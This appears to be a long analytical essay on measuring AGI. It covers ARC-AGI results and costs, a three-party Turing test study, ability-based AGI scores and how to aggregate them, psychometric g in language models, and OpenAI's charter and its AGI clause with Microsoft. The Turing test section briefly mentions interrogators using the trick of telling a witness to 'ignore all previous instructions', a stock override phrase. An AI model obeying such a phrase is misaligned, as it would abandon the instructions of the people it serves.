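In 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work on a problem before they reply. GPT-4 had no such stage in which to try an approach and abandon it. Developers make a reasoning model by training a language model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems with checkable answers, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of working that led to correct answers. It learns to write out long chains of working, often dropping one approach and trying another.

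Developers pay for training once, but reasoning adds a cost every time the model answers. *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* quotes the OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese, who called the company's o3 "the most expensive model ever at test-time", meaning when people use it. The amount of reasoning can vary greatly. Chollet and colleagues describe an ARC puzzle that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word), while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000 on it.

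### o3 and the first ARC puzzles

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) announced that a preview version of o3 had solved 75.7% of 100 unpublished puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. With about 172 times as much computation, it solved 87.5%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering, had scored 5%, and the best entry in that year's competition had scored 55.5%.

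o3 worked through each puzzle six times at the cheaper setting and 1,024 times at the more expensive one, which used about 57 million tokens per puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2* estimates that the two settings cost $200 and $20,000 per puzzle. ARC Prize has since recalculated these costs as $26 and $4,560, using the price of a later model. Paying a person to solve a puzzle cost about $5.

Both of o3's scores were higher than the 64% average of people recruited online to try the public evaluation puzzles, but lower than the scores of the two people who had tried the private puzzles.

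OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this because those puzzles exist to teach test-takers the basic ideas, but ARC Prize had no version trained without them to compare, so it couldn't say how much the training had helped. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model that hadn't been directly trained on the puzzles. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. The lack of direct training may explain some of the drop, but the released model also used less computation, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat.

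Chollet called the preview's result a genuine breakthrough. He thinks of an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human writing. A prompt makes the model fetch a program and run it, which works well unless no stored program fits the task. He thought o3 could combine pieces of its knowledge into a new program for each puzzle. OpenAI had not explained the method, so he guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of thought while another model scored how promising each one was. He thought giving GPT-4 more computation could not have produced these scores.

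He still didn't think o3 was AGI. Even at the more expensive setting, it failed about 9% of the public evaluation puzzles, including some that people find easy. He believed it depended on examples of reasoning that people had written and labelled, so it could not teach itself a new field as AlphaZero had taught itself board games. Early trials also suggested that it might score below 30% on a harder set of puzzles, while a smart person would score over 95% without practice. He wrote that AGI would be here when people could no longer create "tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI".

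o3's cost was a weaker objection. Chollet's 2019 formula measures intelligence relative to the information a learner uses, not the computation, so a $20,000 bill would not have lowered o3's intelligence. Costs also fall over time. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that a system from the start-up Poetiq could solve over 40% of ARC-AGI-1 for less than a cent per puzzle.

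A better reason for caution is that a large combination of low-compute competition programs could already solve 81% of the private puzzles, according to the same ARC Prize announcement. Programmers had built those programs for ARC, so they could score well without general intelligence. A high score was still stronger evidence when it came from o3, which could also write software and answer questions about history.

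### A harder set of puzzles

ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. The new test kept the coloured grids but removed every evaluation puzzle that a program had solved in the 2020 competition, mostly by brute force. Many of the old puzzles needed only one rule, such as "objects fall down", while the new ones tend to combine several. In one, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, resizes the coloured shapes, and fits each into its matching hole. In another, the solver stacks shapes at one side of the grid, and the colour of their outlines determines which side. Some puzzles define their own symbols, for example by using the number of holes in a rectangle to show what colour another shape should be.

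The organisers tested candidate puzzles on 407 people in San Diego, paying them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each puzzle solved. *ARC-AGI-2* reports that people took an average of 2.7 minutes per puzzle. The average for the original puzzles was about 30 seconds, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. The organisers found no clear link between success and a person's occupation or experience with mathematics or programming.

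In ARC Prize's launch table, a "human panel" scores 100% because the organisers kept an evaluation puzzle only if at least two people had solved it, out of the two to ten who tried. The average person scored 60%, which is the fairer comparison for a single model.

Ordinary language models scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2 at its launch. ARC Prize estimated that the o3 preview would score about 4% at its cheaper setting, and the publicly released o3 later scored 2.9%. *ARC-AGI-2* advises readers to treat scores below 5% as noise. Scores then rose much faster than they had on ARC-AGI-1, as ARC Prize (2025) reported that December and its *Results* show for 2026.

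| When | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | GPT-4.5, an ordinary language model | 0% |
| April 2025 | Public o3, medium setting | 2.9% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

Poetiq's harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. The harness had the model write a program for each puzzle, ran the program, and sent back any errors for correction. Competition entrants, who had to work offline with about $50 of computing per submission, scored at most 24% in 2025. By June 2026, a commercial model had passed the 85% required for the competition's main prize, but only open-source entries can win that prize.

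### A new test after every success

The designers began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, three years before o3, because they already knew that brute force could solve many of the original puzzles. So although replacing the test just after a machine had done well on it looks like the AI effect, o3's result did not prompt the work. Chollet had also said throughout 2024 that a high score on ARC would not amount to AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the point at which no tasks remain that are easy for people and hard for AI, so each new version is supposed to measure what is left. Chollet and colleagues call this "continual benchmark adaptation". A third version, made up of interactive games, followed in March 2026.

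So the designers did not invent a new standard in response to o3. But their standard has no fixed point at which it is met, because someone must decide how many people have to find a task easy and how long to search for such tasks before giving up. The designers also studied what reasoning models got wrong and wrote puzzles that targeted those errors. The low first scores showed a real weakness, but they exaggerated how far the models were behind people in general, since people would also do badly on a test built around their own weaknesses.

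A rising score may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Chollet and colleagues found signs of a new kind of contamination when they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think. Their software gives a model each grid as rows of digits and doesn't mention ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct ARC colours for those digits. They concluded that its training data must have included a lot of ARC material.

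A model that can reason a little and has practised heavily on the public puzzles starts with an advantage on the private ones, even if those stay secret, because the two sets are similar. The people in San Diego had only a short tutorial. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether developers had trained models this way deliberately or how much it had raised the scores. The slip is good evidence that the model had seen ARC before, but weak evidence that its score was inflated, because knowing that 3 means green doesn't solve a puzzle.

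The Decoder argued in November 2025 that ARC had become a target for optimisation, which had produced "specialized reasoning machines" rather than general intelligence. That description fits Poetiq's puzzle-solver better than the models that lead the table now. Companies sell those models for all kinds of work, and people would use them even if ARC did not exist.

### The imitation game with three players

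A machine also passed a much older test, the Turing test, in this period. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes experiments that first made news in 2025. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. In the easier two-party version, the interrogator talks to only one party and has no real person for comparison.

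Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The analysis covered 1,023 games, which had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

Some models received only a short prompt, which told them that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them background such as recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to play a young, rather introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona after trying five prompts with seven models. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

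A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator judged it to be the person. If interrogators could not tell the difference, the win rate would be about 50%.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1, short prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
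| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human to the interrogators more often than the actual humans did. The interrogators usually spotted ELIZA, so they weren't simply guessing. But the Prolific workers still mistook ELIZA for a human 27% of the time, which is close to the 30% error rate that Turing forecast, so 30% would be a poor pass mark.

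Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. Only 12% of games included questions on knowledge or reasoning, the sort that Turing had imagined. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a trick such as ordering the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few did either. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style. Some picked a witness as the human because it had made an error or didn't know something.

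### Why few people called it AGI

Few people took the result as a sign that AGI had arrived, and they had several reasons.

One objection was that five minutes with an untrained judge is too easy. In a discussion of *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader didn't want to call it a pass until a machine had succeeded under stricter conditions. Jones and Bergen tested part of this objection by running 396 more games of 15 minutes each, with 205 new participants. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model, still won 59% of its games with the persona. LLaMa won 56%, and ELIZA won 17%. None of these experiments used expert judges, payment for correct verdicts or practice with feedback, so judges might still have identified the machines in a harder version.

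Another objection was that the models might have won by simple tricks, such as using slang. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks alone can't be enough, because a machine has to seem more human than a real person in half of its games. This reply is not very convincing, because if both witnesses spend five minutes on small talk, the interrogator may have little except style to judge by, and the human witnesses had no instructions about what style would work. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play the same character.

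The best reason is that the game measures how human a machine seems, which is no longer closely related to how capable it is. In the experiment, GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability with either prompt, but the persona raised its win rate from 36% to 73%. GPT-4o could write programs and pass exams, yet it did no better than ELIZA. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that they could appear human but were less able to work out how to do so for themselves.

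GPT-4.5 beat people at seeming human in conversation, but in the same months it scored only 10.3% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. Its success in conversation was a poor guide to how it would handle unfamiliar puzzles. Turing had reasonably assumed that a machine would need broad intelligence to keep up a conversation. It does need a good deal of knowledge and skill with language, but anyone who had used a chatbot by 2025 already knew that it had those, so they learned little from the pass.

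### "I know it when I see it"

OpenAI released the public version of o3 on 16 April 2025, and the economist Tyler Cowen wrote, "I think it is AGI, seriously," in *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025) on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He dismissed benchmarks and said he knew AGI when he saw it. He invited readers to ask o3 lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He did not expect financial markets to react, and he thought people would take a long time to learn to use o3 properly.

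Cowen gave examples in a follow-up, Marginal Revolution's *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025). He had asked o3 why early paintings by David Burliuk sell for more than late ones, and how Donald Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee. He judged that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast range of topics. He said he had discussed the Burliuk question with the man at the centre of that market. He admitted that o3 made mistakes and could fail on some questions people find simple, and he didn't mind if others preferred not to call it AGI.

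His challenge is fair to anyone who once pictured AGI as a machine that could discuss any subject better than most experts. As evidence, it has the same weakness as the early demonstrations of GPT-4, since readers saw a few questions chosen by one impressed person. Answers to such questions are also hard to check, and a fluent mistake can look like insight. Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy*, called the argument "half-assed". He also recalled a newspaper columnist's report that Cowen had once posted, and later deleted, a Francis Bacon quotation that ChatGPT had made up.

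Six days after Cowen's announcement, ARC Prize reported that the public version of o3 had scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, called this "conclusive disconfirmation" of Cowen's claim. The result is conclusive only if AGI must be able to do everything ordinary people can do, and Cowen's informal standard did not include grid puzzles. If AGI only has to do most tasks, one very bad result is evidence against o3 being AGI but does not settle the question.

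The same post adds that a human-level score on ARC-AGI-2 would not be any evidence of general intelligence. That can't be right if a low score is evidence against it. A pass can be much weaker evidence than a failure, as in the earlier invented example of a test that many narrow systems could pass, but it must still be some evidence. Anyone who cited o3's 3% against Cowen should therefore have agreed with him at least slightly more about the models that scored over 90% in 2026.

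Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took a position between Cowen and his critics. Quoted in Willison (2025), he said that he didn't know whether o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were AGI, given the problems of definition, but that people could credibly call them "Jagged AGI". He meant that they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable in others that people often needed a human expert to tell which were which. By that description, o3 falls well short of the "highly autonomous systems" in OpenAI's charter.

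## Scoring machines against the range of human abilities, 2025 to 2026

Mollick's phrase "Jagged AGI" leaves open how deep the gaps in a model's abilities are and how many of them matter. In October 2025, 33 researchers proposed a way to measure them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as a machine that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the range of its mental abilities and how good it is at them. Systems receive an AGI Score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. Dan Hendrycks had earlier led the work on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects. The group also included the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, who had dismissed the claims made for GPT-4 and o3.

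### Ten abilities

Morris and colleagues had not said which tasks their Levels of AGI should cover. Hendrycks and colleagues took their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of statistical work on mental tests. The theory arranges abilities in three levels. The general factor, g, is at the top. Broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, are in the middle, and narrow ones, such as scanning a picture for a detail, are at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) counts 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. It also describes how broad abilities can change differently with age, with skill at unfamiliar problems peaking in early adulthood while knowledge can keep growing into old age.

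Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten components, each worth 10% of the total.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic up to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0% | 7% |
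| Working memory | Put some nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film from last weekend | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; answer without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
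| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Some of the tasks are standard psychological tests, such as the Wisconsin card-sorting test, in which the test-taker has to infer the sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. Each ability is worth ten points, divided among narrower abilities. Reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two each for deduction and theory of mind, and one each for planning and adapting to feedback.

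Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples rather than setting a fixed exam, and they let examiners use the best tests available at the time. They usually treat a high score on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and they recommend rewording questions to catch memorised answers. This should make the definition harder to saturate than MMLU was, but two examiners can reach different totals for the same model.

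Aguilera Briones sees an advantage in borrowing the structure from an existing theory, because nobody can then quietly drop an ability from the list after a favoured system fails at it. But Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weights and adapted the tests for machines themselves, and others could reasonably make different choices.

### Where the 57% comes from

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. At least 12 of those points came from handling images and sound, which the version of GPT-4 tested could not do. Reasoning added seven points and mathematics six.

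GPT-4 scored zero on theory of mind, although Peter Lee had lost sleep over its answer to the story about the cat in the basket. The two results need not conflict, because a model can learn the answer to one famous puzzle and still fail varied questions of the same kind. Both models scored three out of ten for speed, even though they read far faster than any person. They earned points for reading, writing and arithmetic, but none on the other seven speed tests, several of which need images or sound.

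Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. The tasks include recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day and following a format agreed earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the deficit to amnesia and call it perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

Nobody seems to have fully scored a 2026 model. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Later models would presumably do better, but the table limits how much some improvements can raise the total score. Hendrycks and colleagues treat ARC-AGI as a test of on-the-spot reasoning, and scores on its second version have since passed 95%. Full marks for reasoning would have raised GPT-5's total by only three points, to 60%.

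*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) argues that AI is about halfway to AGI and that most of the remaining work is ordinary research and engineering. Adam Khoja, who is also one of the 33, gives a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. *Continual Learning*, a blog post about the same results, argues that the zero for memory storage makes AGI's arrival impossible to predict. "Halfway" is a fair description of the score, but it is a poor guide to the time left unless the missing points are about as hard to gain as the earlier ones were.

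### Ninety per cent or zero

Adding up ten scores lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A system with full marks in nine abilities and nothing in the tenth scores 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that if the tenth is memory storage, the system would be seriously impaired despite its high total. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing how the ten ability scores are averaged. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the product zero, so a system that scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth falls from 90% to 0%. A stricter rule counts only the weakest ability.

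These rules can reverse the order of two systems, as some invented profiles show:

| Invented profile | Average | Geometric mean | Weakest ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% in nine abilities, 0% in the tenth | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% in nine abilities, 1% in the tenth | 90.1% | 63% | 1% |
| 60% in all ten | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The geometric mean is awkwardly sensitive to small changes near zero. Raising the specialist's tenth ability from 0% to 1%, which could take only one lucky answer, moves its overall score from far below the all-rounder's to slightly above it.

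Fourati tries to avoid relying on any one rule by using a whole family of them:

Score(*p*) = [(*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*]^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores for the separate abilities, and *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati's coherence score is the average result as *p* runs from −1 to 1.

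| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence score | 7% | 24% |

Fourati gives GPT-5's average as 58%, not 57%. GPT-5's geometric mean would be zero because it has a score of zero, but Fourati replaced each zero with one-millionth, which gives 16%. Using one-billionth instead would give about 8%. The coherence score uses the same substitution, so its exact value also depends partly on an arbitrary constant.

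Fourati argues for strict scoring because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs lasting storage, so a severe weakness in one ability can limit the whole system. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to the 10% to 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, because later models have scored over 95% on those puzzles, and that doesn't show that their memory improved to match.

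A blind adult would score zero for visual processing and therefore have a geometric mean of zero, but nobody doubts that blind people have general intelligence. A rule that denies general intelligence to anyone who fails one of the ten abilities is therefore too strict. A more defensible rule would require only the abilities that are essential to general intelligence. Memory storage is a plausible candidate, but choosing it takes an argument about what intelligence is for, which no formula for combining scores can provide.

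### The common factor

Psychologists often use "general intelligence" to mean something other than a high total. They mean g, the common factor that Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 to explain why people's scores on different mental tests go together. A simple way to extract such a factor from a table of scores has four steps:

1. Give each test-taker a row and each test a column.
2. Rescale the columns so that every test has the same average and spread.
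3. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tests.
4. Find the weighted combination of tests on which the test-takers differ most, called the first principal component. The share of the total variation that it accounts for shows how strong the common factor is.

If every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*, that share is (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*, where *K* is the number of tests. For five tests, it is 20% if they are unrelated, 60% if the correlations are 0.5, and 90% if they are 0.875. In people, the share is typically 40% to 60%.

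A strong common factor doesn't prove that one inner capacity causes all the scores, because the tests may draw on overlapping skills, as Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916. Developers also train language models on much the same text, which is another reason for their scores to show a common factor.

Ilić and Gignac found a common factor that explained about 66% of the variance in language models' scores on 12 benchmarks in four groups. Their paper appeared in 2024, before reasoning models were common.

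*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, tracks the factor over time. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, from February 2019 to December 2025. Only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score, so the main analysis uses the 19 models with results on all five of MMLU, GSM8K, the harder mathematics test MATH, the programming test HumanEval and the science test GPQA Diamond.

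| Models | Number | Share of variation from the common factor |
|---|---|---|
| All with complete results | 19 | 90% |
| The same models, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

The 90% figure is too high because later models are better at nearly everything. Test scores from a group that mixed five-year-olds with adults would show a strong common factor for the same reason. Krakauer therefore subtracted the part of each score that a model's release date predicted, and separately compared models from the same period. Krakauer argues that in 2023 companies were all building larger versions of much the same design. Their models then diverged as some developers specialised in code or reasoning and others added tools.

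The models released after September 2024 seem to differ along a second dimension, which separates recalling knowledge from reasoning at length. But this group contained only four models, and Krakauer says the second dimension cannot be confirmed.

The fall from 92% to 77% is also uncertain, because each figure comes from seven models. Saturation may have caused part of the fall. When most models score near the maximum on a test, the small remaining differences are largely noise, so correlations with other tests shrink even if the models' abilities are as closely linked as before.

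Krakauer also reports that most of the correlations turn negative after the common factor is removed, with a mean of −0.24, and interprets this as evidence that models trade one skill for another. The method would produce nearly that figure anyway. The five tests contribute almost equally to the common factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average. The remaining values must then add up to roughly zero, which makes the average correlation about −0.25. The pattern of correlations is more informative than their average, because MATH and GPQA Diamond still rise together, as do GSM8K and HumanEval, which suggests that reasoning and routine execution are partly separate skills.

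Between the two periods in the table, the models' mean score rose from 59% to 80% while the common factor's share fell, so a weaker common factor does not mean that models are less capable. A common factor describes how models differ, so a single model cannot have one, and a group of models that all perform poorly could have a very strong one. Krakauer is willing to say that AI models exhibit general intelligence "in strictly psychometric terms", but that could be true even if every one of them fell far short of a well-educated adult.

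The factor does affect how much a tester can infer from a few scores. When it is strong, a good result in mathematics predicts good results elsewhere, and further tests add little evidence. If it has weakened, such predictions are less reliable, and testing ten abilities separately is more worthwhile than it was in 2023.

### Human tests, bodies and tools

A test that works for people may measure something else in a machine. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. A person could hardly do this, because learning calculus takes years of storing new memories. GPT-5 learned its mathematics in training and then stopped learning, so the memory test measures only what it can retain after training.

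Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that they want to know what a system can do, and that the tasks are informative about this however the system produces its answers. For example, a system's failure to retain yesterday's instructions matters whether or not its memory resembles a person's. This reply defends using the scores to describe what a system can do, but it is a weaker defence of their further claim to be testing whether machines have the same underlying abilities as people.

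The list also omits physical skill. According to Jolakoski and colleagues, the full theory includes touch, awareness of the body's movements, and motor skill. Todd mentions making a sandwich among the things frontier models cannot do. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that they want to measure a mind rather than the quality of its sensors or limbs.

*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives half the weight in its generality score to a sensory and motor domain. If GPT-5's 57% counted for the other half and it scored zero in that domain, its total would be below 29%. Both lists have a respectable basis in psychology, so the theory alone can't settle whether AGI needs a body, though someone who wants a machine to run a household will prefer the longer list.

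Tools raise a different problem because they can hide a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds that make a system look more general than it is "capability contortions". For example, a developer can put a whole software project into the text that a model reads, which uses working memory in place of long-term memory. This takes a lot of computation, and they say it fails on jobs that need days or weeks of accumulated context. A search engine can make up for unreliable recall of facts, but it does not give the model a lasting memory of its own experience.

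Krakauer takes nearly the opposite view, that intelligence belongs to the person and the tools together. Much of what distinguishes human thought, including writing and mathematics, developed long after the brain had stopped changing much. On this view, testing a modern model without its tools is like measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write.

The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a workaround that never failed would be hard to tell from the ability itself. If an assistant wrote notes and reread them each morning, it could recall yesterday's shopping list, and an examiner who allowed notes would have to give it a point. But it might still fail to get better at a job after a month of practice, which people do without writing anything down. Longer tests would reveal that difference, while banning notes would mainly show that the assistant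 relies on them.

### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

Dhar and colleagues would leave intelligence out of the evaluation. They separate three assumptions that researchers tend to conflate. Generality is the aim of doing well across many tasks. Stability is the belief that a fixed set of tasks can represent ability, and they cite *A Definition of AGI* as an example of the search for such a set. Realism is the belief that an inner capacity called intelligence explains success.

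They illustrate the difference with engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer aims for good results across all the games. Another decides that only handball and badminton matter and builds a robot that fails at polo. A third tries to build "athletic intelligence" itself, but no single design satisfies the conflicting demands of the three sports. The story is a little unfair, since the successful engineer knows about polo from the start, but it shows that someone can aim for breadth without believing in a fixed list or a hidden capacity.

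Dhar and colleagues answer the objection that intelligence is real by arguing, much as Thomson did, that overlapping tasks could produce the correlations on their own, so evaluators do not need the extra assumption. They also favor using many tasks because averaging over *n* independent tasks reduces the error in an estimate of performance by a factor of about √*n*, so 100 tasks give an estimate about ten times as precise as one. But real benchmarks overlap heavily, as Krakauer's correlations show, so 100 similar ones would help much less.

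Their own measure of generality can rate a weaker system as more general than a stronger one. They plot a system's success against task difficulty, measure how widely its successes are spread along the difficulty scale, and define generality as 1 divided by that spread. Suppose one system can do every task up to difficulty 1, another can do every task up to difficulty 4, and neither can do anything harder. Under their formula, the first is eight times as general as the second. The measure makes sense only when read alongside how much a system can do.

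Even without the word "intelligence", anyone scoring a machine must still choose how much each ability counts. Dhar and colleagues use *Q* for the distribution that sets how much each task counts, and giving ten abilities 10% each is one choice of *Q*. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately chose one that ignores wages. They use a separate name, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, and they say that some such types of AI could arrive before or after AGI.

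## Paid work as the measure, 2018 to 2026

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately kept wages out of their definition of AGI, but OpenAI's 2018 charter had defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter also promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it, typically once the rival had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Determining when this promise applies requires a more exact definition of AGI than the charter gives.

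### Loose and strict readings

The definition has four conditions, and people can read each of them loosely or strictly.

| Condition | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Highly autonomous | Finishes a task that someone has set, without help along the way | Holds down a job for months, deciding what needs doing and noticing its own mistakes |
| Outperform humans | Matches an average worker for less money | Does better work than experienced professionals, at no greater cost |
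| Most | More than half of the tasks people do on computers | Nearly every occupation |
| Economically valuable work | Separate tasks that somebody would pay for | Everything in paid jobs, including physical work and dealing with people |

Under the loose readings, a model would be AGI if it could do 55% of office tasks as well as an average employee, and more cheaply. The strict readings would also require it to be better at plumbing than most plumbers. Todd reads "most" strictly. He thinks the definition requires that, for almost any job, an employer would rather hire the AI than a person, and early in 2026 he considered this clearly untrue. One of his examples was organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. He thought models were worse than almost anyone at managing things that take more than a couple of days.

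"Most" is ambiguous even with an agreed percentage, because the percentage could count tasks or whole jobs. Suppose an economy has 100 jobs, each made up of ten equally valuable tasks. A machine that can do six tasks in every job can do 60% of the work but cannot take over a single job. A machine that can do every task in 60 of the jobs and nothing in the rest can also do 60% of the work, and it could replace 60 people.

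A definition based on paid work also needs a date, because the jobs people are paid to do change. In 1800 most Americans worked on farms. Machines now do most of the work they did, people have moved into other jobs, and farming is a small part of the economy. If AI makes one kind of work after another very cheap, people may keep moving to whatever it can't yet do, and AI might never do most of the work that people are paid for at the time. An examiner could avoid this by fixing the list of jobs in advance, for example by using the jobs that existed in 2018.

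### Replacing jobs one at a time

In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus points out that a set of narrow systems, one for each job, would meet the standard in OpenAI's charter without being general. The charter allows this because it refers to "systems" in the plural. Nilsson's employment test has the same problem. Marcus prefers a definition he agreed on with Goertzel and Legg in 2023, which requires a flexible, general intelligence at least as resourceful and reliable as a person's.

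One reply is that the collection could not stay narrow for long. Jobs change, so engineers would have to keep rebuilding the systems, and engineering is itself economically valuable work. If machines did that engineering too, then some machine could produce a competent worker for almost any new job, which is close to what people mean by general intelligence. This reply works for the strict reading of "most". If machines did 55% of all work, the engineering could easily be in the 45% that people still did, and Marcus's objection would still hold.

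The objection has less force against existing systems. The models that do best on current tests of paid work are general-purpose models that people also use to write letters and plan holidays. So although a collection of narrow systems could in principle meet the charter's definition, companies do not seem to be trying to build one.

### The AGI clause

For several years, a good deal of money depended on the definition of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces that phrase through the companies' later statements. In 2023, VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had "attained AGI". Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover an AGI system.

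OpenAI could therefore end some of Microsoft's rights by making an announcement. Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so prematurely (Fortune, 2025).

In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement set a more concrete test. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That total was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI gave investors. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

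Marcus called the definition absurd, since by that standard Apple's iPhones had achieved AGI long ago. The comparison is a little unfair, because the reported wording concerned what OpenAI's systems were able to earn. But he is right that profit is a poor measure of ability, since it also depends on whether a developer charges for its model and how much it advertises. The threshold makes more sense as a way of protecting investors, because OpenAI could not use AGI to cut Microsoft off until its systems were able to earn everything the early investors could claim.

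In October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. As Microsoft (2025) described the terms, verification would have had several effects:

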